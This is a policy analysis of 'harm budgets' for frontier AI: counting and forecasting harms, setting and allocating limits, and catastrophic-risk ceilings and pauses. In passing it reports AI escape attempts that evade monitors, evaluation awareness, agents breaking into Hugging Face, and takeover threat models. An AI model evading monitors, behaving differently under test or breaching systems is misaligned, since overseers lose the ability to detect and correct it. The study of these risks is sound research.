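If a monitor catches a known share of harms, dividing the recorded number by that share gives an estimate of the total. Fifty recorded harms at a 50% detection rate and 90 at a 90% rate would both count as 100 against the budget, so a developer would gain nothing from a monitor that misses half. AISI tests the monitor it uses to detect cheating on examples that people have already identified, to see how many it misses, and a harm monitor could be tested the same way. The test works only for harms that resemble the known examples.

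Detection rates also go out of date. In the least protected of AISI's simulated test environments, 45% of escape attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

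Two independent searches can be used to estimate the total number of incidents when nobody knows the detection rate, as ecologists do when counting animals. If one search finds n₁ incidents, another finds n₂, and m of them appear in both, the total is about n₁ × n₂ / m. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins. Anthropic came across a fourth while gathering records for METR, and a later scan of about 481 million records found the same four and no others as serious. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that the searches missed none. But the numbers are tiny, and both searches relied on AI and on signs of internet access, so they could have missed the same incidents.

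The same searches show why a charge against the budget should not depend on the rate of incidents. The company found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000, and four in 481 million records, or one in 120 million. The second rate looks about 2,500 times better, even though the company had found one more break-in.

### Forecasts before release

A new model has no incidents to count, so the first harm counted against its budget has to be estimated from tests. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on a pattern in p, the chance that a question draws out a harmful answer. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, −ln p for the question with the highest p often falls by a roughly constant proportion.

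Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-100,000 chance. Then −ln p falls by one-sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. If it falls by one-sixth again with each further tenfold increase in questions, it reaches about 8.0 for the worst of 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 3,000. The developer can then combine the forecast probabilities of all the questions into the chance of at least one harmful answer.

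The dangerous error for a harm budget is a forecast that is too low. In the misuse tests, 34% of the method's forecasts for the worst question were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The tests extrapolated at most about a thousandfold, and they assumed that real users ask the same kinds of questions as testers, which misusers will not do. Jones and colleagues suggest also running the method on live traffic to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This would show roughly how fast the deployment was using up its harm budget before any harm occurred.

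Models that recognize tests make the forecasts less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly in those runs and as it would in deployment in the other 4%, so its rate of misbehavior in deployment is 25 times the measured rate.

The true error is probably smaller, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. The error could also go the other way. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating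 that their surroundings were simulated. Models like these might look more dangerous in tests than in real use. AISI's finding therefore doesn't provide a correction factor, but it is a good reason to set the first charge cautiously and revise it as evidence from real use comes in.

These tests don't show how much damage a successful attack would do. To estimate that damage, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an AI version of the US program in which insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The Treasury sets one detailed scenario a year. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

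The program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and an AI version could give regulators a common estimate of how severe each type of disaster would be. But the insurers estimate only the loss if an attack happens, so someone else has to estimate its probability before the risk can be counted against the budget. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that AI disasters could be global and trigger one another, which insurers' models of a single attack would not capture.

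### The incentive to under-report

A company that looks harder for harm uses up its budget faster. When Anthropic searched further, its count of break-ins rose from three to four. If each incident used one unit of a harm budget, the extra search would have increased the amount used by a third.

A higher charge for concealed incidents could remove the incentive to hide them. If outsiders discover 10% of the incidents a company hides, the charge for a hidden incident has to be at least ten times the normal charge, or hiding incidents will lower the company's average charge. Companies that are breached can help uncover incidents. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Dubach. But a person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot keeps no such records, and AI companies have no independent observers like those on Hawaii's swordfish boats.

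Outside investigators see only what a company lets them examine. Greenblatt notes that METR's inquiry was largely limited to July 7 to 13 and did not cover the extent of the breach, although OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. A regulator who wanted to count the whole episode against a harm budget would have to rely on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts.

Reporting laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that exposes customer data may not qualify. The EU code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches and allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the type of harm. Both deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, which can be months after it happens. Anthropic did not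 find the January 2026 break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 until August.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log their models' misbehavior systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigations. A harm budget would need that log to include small incidents too, because they can use up a company's allowance even if the law doesn't require the company to report any of them.

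## How large the budget should be and who gets a share

There is no agreed limit on how much harm from frontier AI is acceptable, and without one even an accurate count of harm is of little use. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it is unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) offers ways to measure the danger from AI-assisted hacking but no single limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* covers eight types of risk, from weapons to discrimination. It recommends wide safety margins, comparison with a suitable base case, and limits that many different groups help to set. It does not give definitive estimates of likelihood, so a regulator could not add up its recommendations into a total.

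Suppose 100 million people use the invented chatbot, which holds 1 billion conversations a month, and a regulator has to set its yearly budget of deaths.

### Copying limits from aviation and nuclear power

The best reason to copy an existing limit is that society has already argued about it for decades, and no AI company had a hand in choosing it. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK's limits for nuclear power. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. For 100 million users, the first figure would allow 10,000 deaths a year and the second 100. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed an even wider range, according to Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Starr's upper bound was also 1 in 10,000, but the design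 target was 1 in 100 million, or one death a year among the chatbot's users. (The passage they quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which would make it ten.)

Aviation limits are harder to copy because AI use has no clear equivalent of a flight. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. Applying that limit to each conversation would allow the chatbot to cause 400 deaths a year, while applying it to each user's year of use would allow about three.

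The benchmarks can also change. Guerra and Khlaaf describe policy initiatives to lower nuclear safety standards so that companies can build reactors faster.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced the older limits with weaker ones and justified this by citing a supposed arms race with China. Their main concern is military AI. They note that companies promise a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but give no numbers. In contrast, engineers rate protective systems such as automatic shutdowns on a numerical scale of safety integrity levels. A system at the lowest level is allowed to fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed, and one at the highest level in 0.001% to 0.01%.

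Meta's 80% standard for a safeguard against biological weapons would not reach even the lowest level. The comparison is rough, since one missed refusal seldom leads to a weapon and a company can add other safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West show convincingly that AI limits are vague, but it is harder to show how much weaker they are because most contain nothing to measure.

### Weighing costs against benefits

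A copied limit does not account for the cost of meeting it. Cost-benefit analysis starts from that cost, and a major advantage is that it directs money to the safeguards that save the most lives. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) reports that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Suppose the chatbot's developer has three options.

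| Safeguards | Deaths per year | Added cost per year | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – | – |
| Automatic filter | 300 | $1.4 billion | $2 million |
| Filter and human review | 100 | $4 billion more | $20 million |

At $10 million per life, the filter is worth its cost but human review is not. The budget should therefore be 300 deaths a year, if the chatbot's benefits exceed $4.4 billion ($1.4 billion for the filter plus $3 billion for the deaths). The UK's "broadly acceptable" level gives a budget of 100 for the same chatbot and would require human review. The two methods differ by 200 deaths and $4 billion a year. Under Starr's design target, the developer could not offer the chatbot with any of these safeguards.

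The method's weakness is that the developer supplies most of the figures. If it convinced the regulator that the filter cost $8 billion, the cost per death avoided would rise to $11.4 million and the budget to 1,000. The method also weighs users' convenience against the deaths of people who may never have used the chatbot. Koessler and colleagues treat such choices as value judgments, including how much the cost of safeguards should count and what to do when all the estimates are uncertain.

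### Human performance as the baseline

Another approach is to allow AI as much harm as people would cause doing the same work. If human advisers would have caused 500 deaths over the same conversations, a chatbot that causes 300 saves 200 lives. A budget of 100 deaths would shut it down partway through the year and send its users back to more dangerous human advice.

This argument is strong only when the AI replaces a person. Suppose only a fifth of the conversations replace human advice, and the other users would otherwise have asked nobody and come to no harm. The human baseline then falls from 500 deaths to 100, and the chatbot adds 200.

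Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a limit for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A faulty update can also cause many AI harms at once, whereas human advisers mostly make mistakes separately, and equal yearly averages would hide that difference.

### Asking the public

The people at risk have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech points out in a University of Queensland news release (2026) that these people bear most of the harm from AI but have little power to reduce it. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) note that food and drug companies are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and want governments, academics and civil society to help set the limits for AI.

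Noetel reports on a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

These answers show that many people want strict limits, but not what the budget should be. The aviation standard could mean three deaths a year or 400, and the public is evenly split on whether to refuse a 1% risk. Respondents also didn't have to give up a product they use. A legislature is slower, but it can hear from people on both sides and pass a standard that courts can enforce, as Congress did for pesticides. In Starr's view, experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave the decision to others. That division of labor seems right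 here. A legislature can use the other three methods to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each limit, but none of them can justify leaving the choice to a developer.

### How much catastrophic risk could growth justify?

For the largest risks, economists have tried to calculate an answer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in each year of use. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

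g ≥ δ × v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. The right-hand side is then 6%, and society should use the AI. As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when v reaches 10.

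How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If risk aversion is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If risk aversion is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side starts at 12%, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones acknowledges that both risk figures are made up.

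A second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the start and calculates the highest risk worth taking. In this model, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

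At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, extra consumption soon stops making life much better, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a little more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk because they directly offset the possible loss of life.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a far lower limit: society should tolerate an extinction risk of at most 0.28%, assuming a risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%. (The paper gives 0.0028% in one sentence but 0.28% in its table.) The maximum is 45% with a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

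The two papers differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how good life already is. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones puts people today at six-sevenths of the highest possible well-being. Growiec and Prettner's results imply more than 99% even at 1.5, so growth could add almost nothing. Neither assumption comes from data about AI. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the people who decide, such as political leaders and heads of AI companies, may be unusually willing to take risks.

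A regulator should not adopt any of these percentages as a budget, because they are break-even points. A society that accepted a 4.9% risk of extinction in return for 10% growth would be no better off than without AI. The 4.9% also has to cover every company and every year. A single company that imposed a 1% risk each month, the limit the AI Futures Project gives as an example, would use it up in five months.

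Society can also pay to lower the risk before accepting it. Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on this is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), doing safety research first lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

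### Who bears the harm

These methods all produce a total, which does not show who gets hurt. If 300 deaths a year are spread evenly across the chatbot's 100 million users, each user has a yearly risk of 3 in a million. If the deaths instead all fell on 1 million people who never use the chatbot and get nothing from it, such as patients of hospitals that criminals attack with its help, each of them would have a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000. That is three times the UK's limit for nuclear power.

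The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each also benefits from being allowed to drive. The hospital patients have no such arrangement with the chatbot's users.

Contractualists reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so a small convenience for 100 million people cannot outweigh one person's death. Applied strictly, this would seem to forbid air travel, because everyone knows some passengers will die. Johann Frick and some other contractualists therefore judge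 each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. A user who benefits from the chatbot could reasonably accept a risk of 3 in a million, while a patient who gains nothing could reasonably reject 3 in 10,000. This version supports adding a limit on each person's risk to the limit on total harm.

Viscusi's *Risk Equity* objects that limits on individual risk waste lives, and proposes spending the same amount per life saved everywhere, which saves more people in total. In the example, human review costs $20 million for each death it prevents, and the same money could save ten people wherever a life costs $2 million to save. The objection is serious when a government is dividing up its own safety spending. It is much weaker when a developer saves $4 billion by leaving out human review, because nothing obliges the developer to spend that money on saving other people.

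Nobody can measure each person's risk from a chatbot, but a regulator could set limits for groups. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for the hospital patients would allow at most 100 of the 300 deaths to be among them. The groups would have to be fairly large, since chance alone often uses up a small budget.

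### Dividing the budget among companies

If several developers share one budget, each needs to know its share. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an unsigned web page, applies the options from climate policy to AI, including equal shares, shares in proportion to past use, auctions, and trade.

Suppose an industry of three developers is allowed to cause 1,000 serious harms a year. Without new safeguards, developer A would cause 900, B 450 and C 150, so together they must avoid 500. Avoiding one harm costs A $100,000, B $200,000 and C $400,000. All three have the same rate of harm per conversation, so dividing the budget in proportion to past use would allow A 600 harms, B 300 and C 100.

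| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | A newcomer that would cause 100 harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no trade | $57 million | $23 million | Nothing | Has no share unless the regulator divides the budget again |
| Past use, no trade | $30 million | $30 million | $20 million | Has no share, so it cannot launch |
| Past use, trade at $150,000 per harm | $20 million | $22.5 million | $7.5 million | Pays A $15 million |
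| Auction at $100,000 per harm | $90 million | $45 million | $15 million | Pays the government $10 million |

(The payments include both safeguards and shares, and those for A, B and C are from before the newcomer arrives.)

Trade lowers the total cost from $80 million to $50 million, because A avoids all 500 harms cheaply and sells its 200 spare shares to B and C. An auction leads to the same safeguards, but the developers also pay the government $100 million for the shares. Each share costs $100,000 because A would rather avoid a harm than pay more than that for a share.

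Dividing the budget according to past use is the easiest method to introduce, because the largest companies have the least reason to oppose it. It is also the hardest on newcomers, which have to buy their whole allowance from competitors that might refuse to sell. Developers who expected such a rule would have a reason to expand quickly before the regulator measured their use. An auction applies the same rules to old and new companies, although it favors those with the most cash. A regulator could also give out most shares by past use and reserve some for newcomers.

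Governments have tested these rules on air pollution. In 1995 the United States began using tradable allowances to limit sulfur dioxide from power plants. It gave most of the allowances away based on past fuel use, and most new plants had to buy theirs. Emissions fell below the limit. The European Union's carbon market began in 2005 with more free allowances than companies needed, and their price fell almost to zero in 2007. Trading made the sound American limit cheaper to meet, but it could not make up for the European limit being too generous.

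The American program also had monitors in the smokestacks, and AI harm has no equivalent. If C detected only half of its harms, it would report 150 but cause 300. With equal shares, it could sell the 183 it appeared not to need, and the industry would cause 1,150 harms while reporting 1,000. Trade can also shift harm from one group of people to another, so the limits for groups would have to apply no matter who bought the shares.

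A company with several models can divide its share among them as it likes, as long as it is accountable for the total. Banerjee and Raju also set separate limits within a single system, for its data, hardware and model. If these limits were 4, 2 and 4, a system with risks of 5, 1 and 2 would need correcting because its data risk was too high, even though its total risk of 8 was below the combined limit of 10. Separate limits help engineers find the source of a problem, but Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the three parts interact and that a system's behavior may not reveal how much risk comes from each.

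## Budgets for a catastrophe that can happen only once

Fisheries managers could close Hawaii's swordfish fishery after it caught its seventeenth loggerhead turtle. No regulator could respond that way to a permanent loss of human control over AI, because by then it would have no power. Such a catastrophe therefore needs a risk budget, from which the probability of the event is deducted in advance. That probability stays deducted after a safe month, because restoring it would keep the budget full until the disaster happened.

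Assessors can estimate that probability only if they agree on what the event is. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) predicts that an AI takeover would involve many steps, each giving AI a little more power. One possible marker is the moment a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, but that is vague. Another is a billion deaths, which might come long after governments had lost the ability to intervene. The paper leans toward early markers. Assessors who use an early marker will report a higher probability than those who use a late one, so a regulator has to fix the definition before they make their estimates.

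### A limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project lists four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI. It could pause improvements to frontier models. It could make companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power for outside customers and for published safety research. It could bar them from using models less than, say, nine months old in AI research. Or it could limit the risk itself, which the AI Futures Project considers the best approach if the government does it well, though it would take longer to prepare.

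Under this option, several independent assessors would have the same access to each frontier company as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a set future period, and the government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. One example of a limit is 1% existential risk per company per month. A company could meet it by slowing down, or by switching to algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A limit on computing power would not give companies this reason to choose the safer algorithms.

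The 1% comes from a worked example in which 18 months pass between AI fully automating coding and AI outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75% if AI development continues at full speed. They think that with the risk limit, the US could cut this to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. A 40% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Dividing this by three companies and 18 months gives 0.0095 per company per month, or roughly 1%.

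That calculation works only if development still takes 18 months, yet the purpose of the limit is to slow development when it is dangerous.

| Length of the period | Monthly limit per company for a 40% total | Total risk if all three companies use 1% every month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.94% | 42% |
| 24 months | 0.71% | 52% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 60% |
| 36 months | 0.47% | 66% |

Adding companies raises the total risk just as adding months does. If five companies each took a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total would also reach 60%. The example limit is therefore a ceiling on each company's monthly risk, not a budget for the total.

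The authors have many doubts about their own proposal, which they developed in about a week. They call the 1% "enormously high" compared with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a month at that limit would have a risk about 14,000 times lower than 1%. But they also think companies might find even 1% extremely hard to achieve while AI is changing so fast. They worry that companies will press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the system to punish a company it dislikes, because nobody can prove that a judgment about risk was biased. A monthly limit may also do little to encourage safety research that reduces risk only years later.

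### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same worked example to ask whether a government could promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. In Gan's model, AI capability F rises from 0, when AI automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms the top experts. The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × f] × e^(−S),

where f is the speed at which capability is rising. The other terms are:

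- State hazard, h(F), is the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. It accrues every month, because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions.
- Step hazard, k(F), is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It accrues with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.
- Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. Adding 0.69 to S (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard of every later model.

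A lab divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the lab's total computing power doubles every six months. Capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast, so three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

Gan takes the limit on delay from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. The lab may therefore reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, so the longest permitted period is 30 months.

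Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), states the assumption that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, for example because an AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. If the danger continued, a budget for these 30 months would not cover the later risk.

### What the ceiling guarantees

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Over 30 months this allows a cumulative hazard of 1.48, so the ceiling only keeps the chance of catastrophe below about 77%. In the same scenario, full-speed development with no limits has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

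Suppose the government instead set a total risk budget of 10%. That is a cumulative hazard of 0.105, which companies running at Gan's ceiling would use up in about two months. Even the weakest model in the scenario has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so keeping it in use for 30 months with no progress in safety would use two-thirds of the budget.

Actual risk can be far below what the ceiling allows, depending on how the lab complies. The simplest way to comply is to carry on as usual until the hazard reaches the ceiling, then slow down just enough to stay there and move the spare research computing power to safety work. In Gan's simulation, this leaves a 64.5% chance of catastrophe, because the lab spends many months at the ceiling.

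### Learning first

Gan's alternative is for the lab to do safety research first and then repeat the development it would have done at full speed:

1. For 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and does not improve its models' capabilities.
2. By then its computing power has quadrupled. It can now repeat the original research path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%.
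3. It puts the other 87.5% into safety research until month 30, when it reaches the final level of capability exactly a year late.

Customers get no service for those 30 months, so they lose all of the value of the first two years. They lose only 13% of the value of the first five years, because services are worth far more once the models are better and the lab has more computing power. Under another version that also stays below the ceiling, customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value. In that version, the lab does only safety research for 7.5 months and keeps serving some customers during development.

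The table compares the plans with both the ceiling and a 10% budget, using Gan's main assumption about how well safety research works.

| Plan | Chance of catastrophe | Stays under the ceiling? | Stays within a 10% budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | No | No |
| Slow down only on reaching the ceiling | 64.5% | Yes | No |
| Learn for 12 months, then repeat development with 5% on safety | 9% | No | Yes |
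| Learn for 7.5 months, then repeat development with 40% on safety | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| Learn for 12 months, then repeat development with 87.5% on safety | 2% | Yes | Yes |

The ceiling allows a plan with a 64.5% chance of catastrophe and rules out one with a 9% chance, because the second plan briefly exceeds the monthly limit near the end. If the purpose is to keep total risk low, the budget is a better rule for choosing between these plans. Gan also observes that a budget set in cumulative hazard would directly limit the probability of catastrophe, though companies would still have to learn enough about safety before the deadline.

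At the final level of capability, a model built with no safety knowledge would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. That is 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all its computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months. If safety research works at less than 57% of the assumed rate, 30 months are too few, and the lab cannot keep both promises under any plan. Learning first is certain to work only if the research works at 69% or more of the assumed rate. At exactly 69%, which Gan calls the productivity bound, the plan with the most safety research leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 2%.

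The 75%, the 40% and the 18 months are judgments from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from the same example by treating the fall from 75% to 40% as the result of a one-year pause. On that reading, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, but nobody has measured whether the real figure is close to that.

Some of the results depend heavily on these choices. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, customers would lose 43% of the five-year value under the plan with the most safety research. If half of what researchers learned from early models no longer applied to the final ones, that plan would need safety research to work slightly better than Gan assumes. The advantage of learning first is much less certain than the precise percentages make it look.

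### When slowing down adds risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." In Gan's model, slower progress has this benefit only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer. Otherwise it can make matters worse.

Suppose a series of models has a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the steps between them add 0.2 in total. If development takes 12 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.2 = 0.32, which gives a 27% chance of catastrophe. If it takes 24 months and nobody learns anything, the steps still add 0.2, but the state hazard adds up to 0.24 instead of 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 36%.

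Gan tests this with the AI Futures Project's other options. Minimum shares for customers and safety research would stretch development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieved nothing, these minimums would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%. Making researchers use older models would raise it to about 92%, because that rule causes most of its delay late in development, when the models in use are most dangerous.

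A ceiling can backfire in the same way. When Gan makes safety research a quarter as productive and keeps the full-speed risk at 75%, the lab that slows down only on reaching the ceiling has a 95% chance of catastrophe, because its monthly hazard is lower but lasts years longer. Under a budget, the risk from each extra month would count against the allowance.

An early pause is an exception. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. The weakest model is not very dangerous, and the lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause also depends on Gan's assumption that a given gain in capability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If rapid jumps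 are especially dangerous, the burst of progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

### Speed limits

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a law that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. Anthropic has begun a small version of such a limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law.

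Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly short. If AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach some dangerous level, the waits would add up to 84 days at most. The real delay would probably be shorter, since Anthropic could keep using its older models for the same research. The criticism seems fair, though Anthropic describes the wait as a small first step and an experiment.

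*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a more general case for speed limits. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may prove good or bad, and it cannot scale back down. Both scaling up and waiting provide information about the technology, but scaling up may lock in something dangerous and waiting delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it bears too little of the harm or gets too much of the gain.

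The regulator sets a cap for each period at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information, and adjusts the cap as news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. The cap stops a company that wants to go further. If a company stays below the cap despite its appetite for risk, it has a good reason for caution, and society benefits from that caution at least as much as the company does.

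Their second result is awkward for harm budgets. Among all the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive cap is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. It depends on the current state of the technology and what the regulator knows now, not on how much risk the company took to get there. A company that gambled last year and was lucky has the same cap as one that reached the same point carefully, if the regulator has learned the same things about the technology. A budget would leave the company that gambled with a smaller allowance. In the model, a regulator that had promised a budget might therefore want to relax it after the gamble paid off.

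However, the model assumes that the regulator always pursues society's interests. A regulator under pressure from companies may relax a limit for worse reasons than new information. The model also treats harm as a continuing loss from a bad technology, rather than one event that nobody survives to learn from. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. They thought in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and so AI might still be some distance from needing any such policy.

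### Pauses that a forecast triggers

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI systems estimate the risks. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would forecast the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a lab carried on with its plans. A forecast above a set level would pause further development while people conducted an extensive audit. Development could resume once the forecast risk of disaster from resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

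Each forecast needs a question as precise as a contract on a betting market. In Abaluck's hypothetical example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least 1 million people by June 2029, with the model as a substantial contributing cause.

The proposal has a clear condition for restarting, which many proposals for a pause lack. Abaluck leaves the risk level that would trigger a pause to later work, saying only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. Even if that level were set, it would be a threshold for each year's risk rather than a budget for total risk. If the threshold were 10% a year, a lab whose risk stayed at 9% a year for ten years would never have to pause, though the chance of disaster over the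 decade would be 61%.

Abaluck suggests that the agency might combine its forecasts by using the highest of them. Five independent disasters with a 9% chance each would then count as a 9% risk, although the chance of at least one is 38%. The agency could instead convert each forecast to a cumulative hazard, add these up, and charge the total to a budget.

Labs would have reasons to hide information, and so might the AI systems under review. Abaluck would keep the identity of the forecasting models secret, use models from different developers to make collusion less likely, and punish concealment with fines, loss of the right to train models, or prosecution. The forecasting models would run in a sealed environment that releases only the probabilities and a confidential explanation for the regulator. Abaluck concedes that nobody can entirely prevent a frontier model from hiding code.

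### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

AI systems have become better at forecasting. Abaluck compares their accuracy with people's using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). By June 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the median public participant, but still worse than "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. Abaluck would therefore supplement AI forecasts with human ones until the systems catch up. Access to a lab's internal records might also give AI systems an advantage over outside forecasters.

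Risk estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened can't be scored against past cases, and a safe record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even 100 safe months would be only about 2.5 times as likely at a monthly risk of 0.1% as at 1%, and the models would have changed many times by then.

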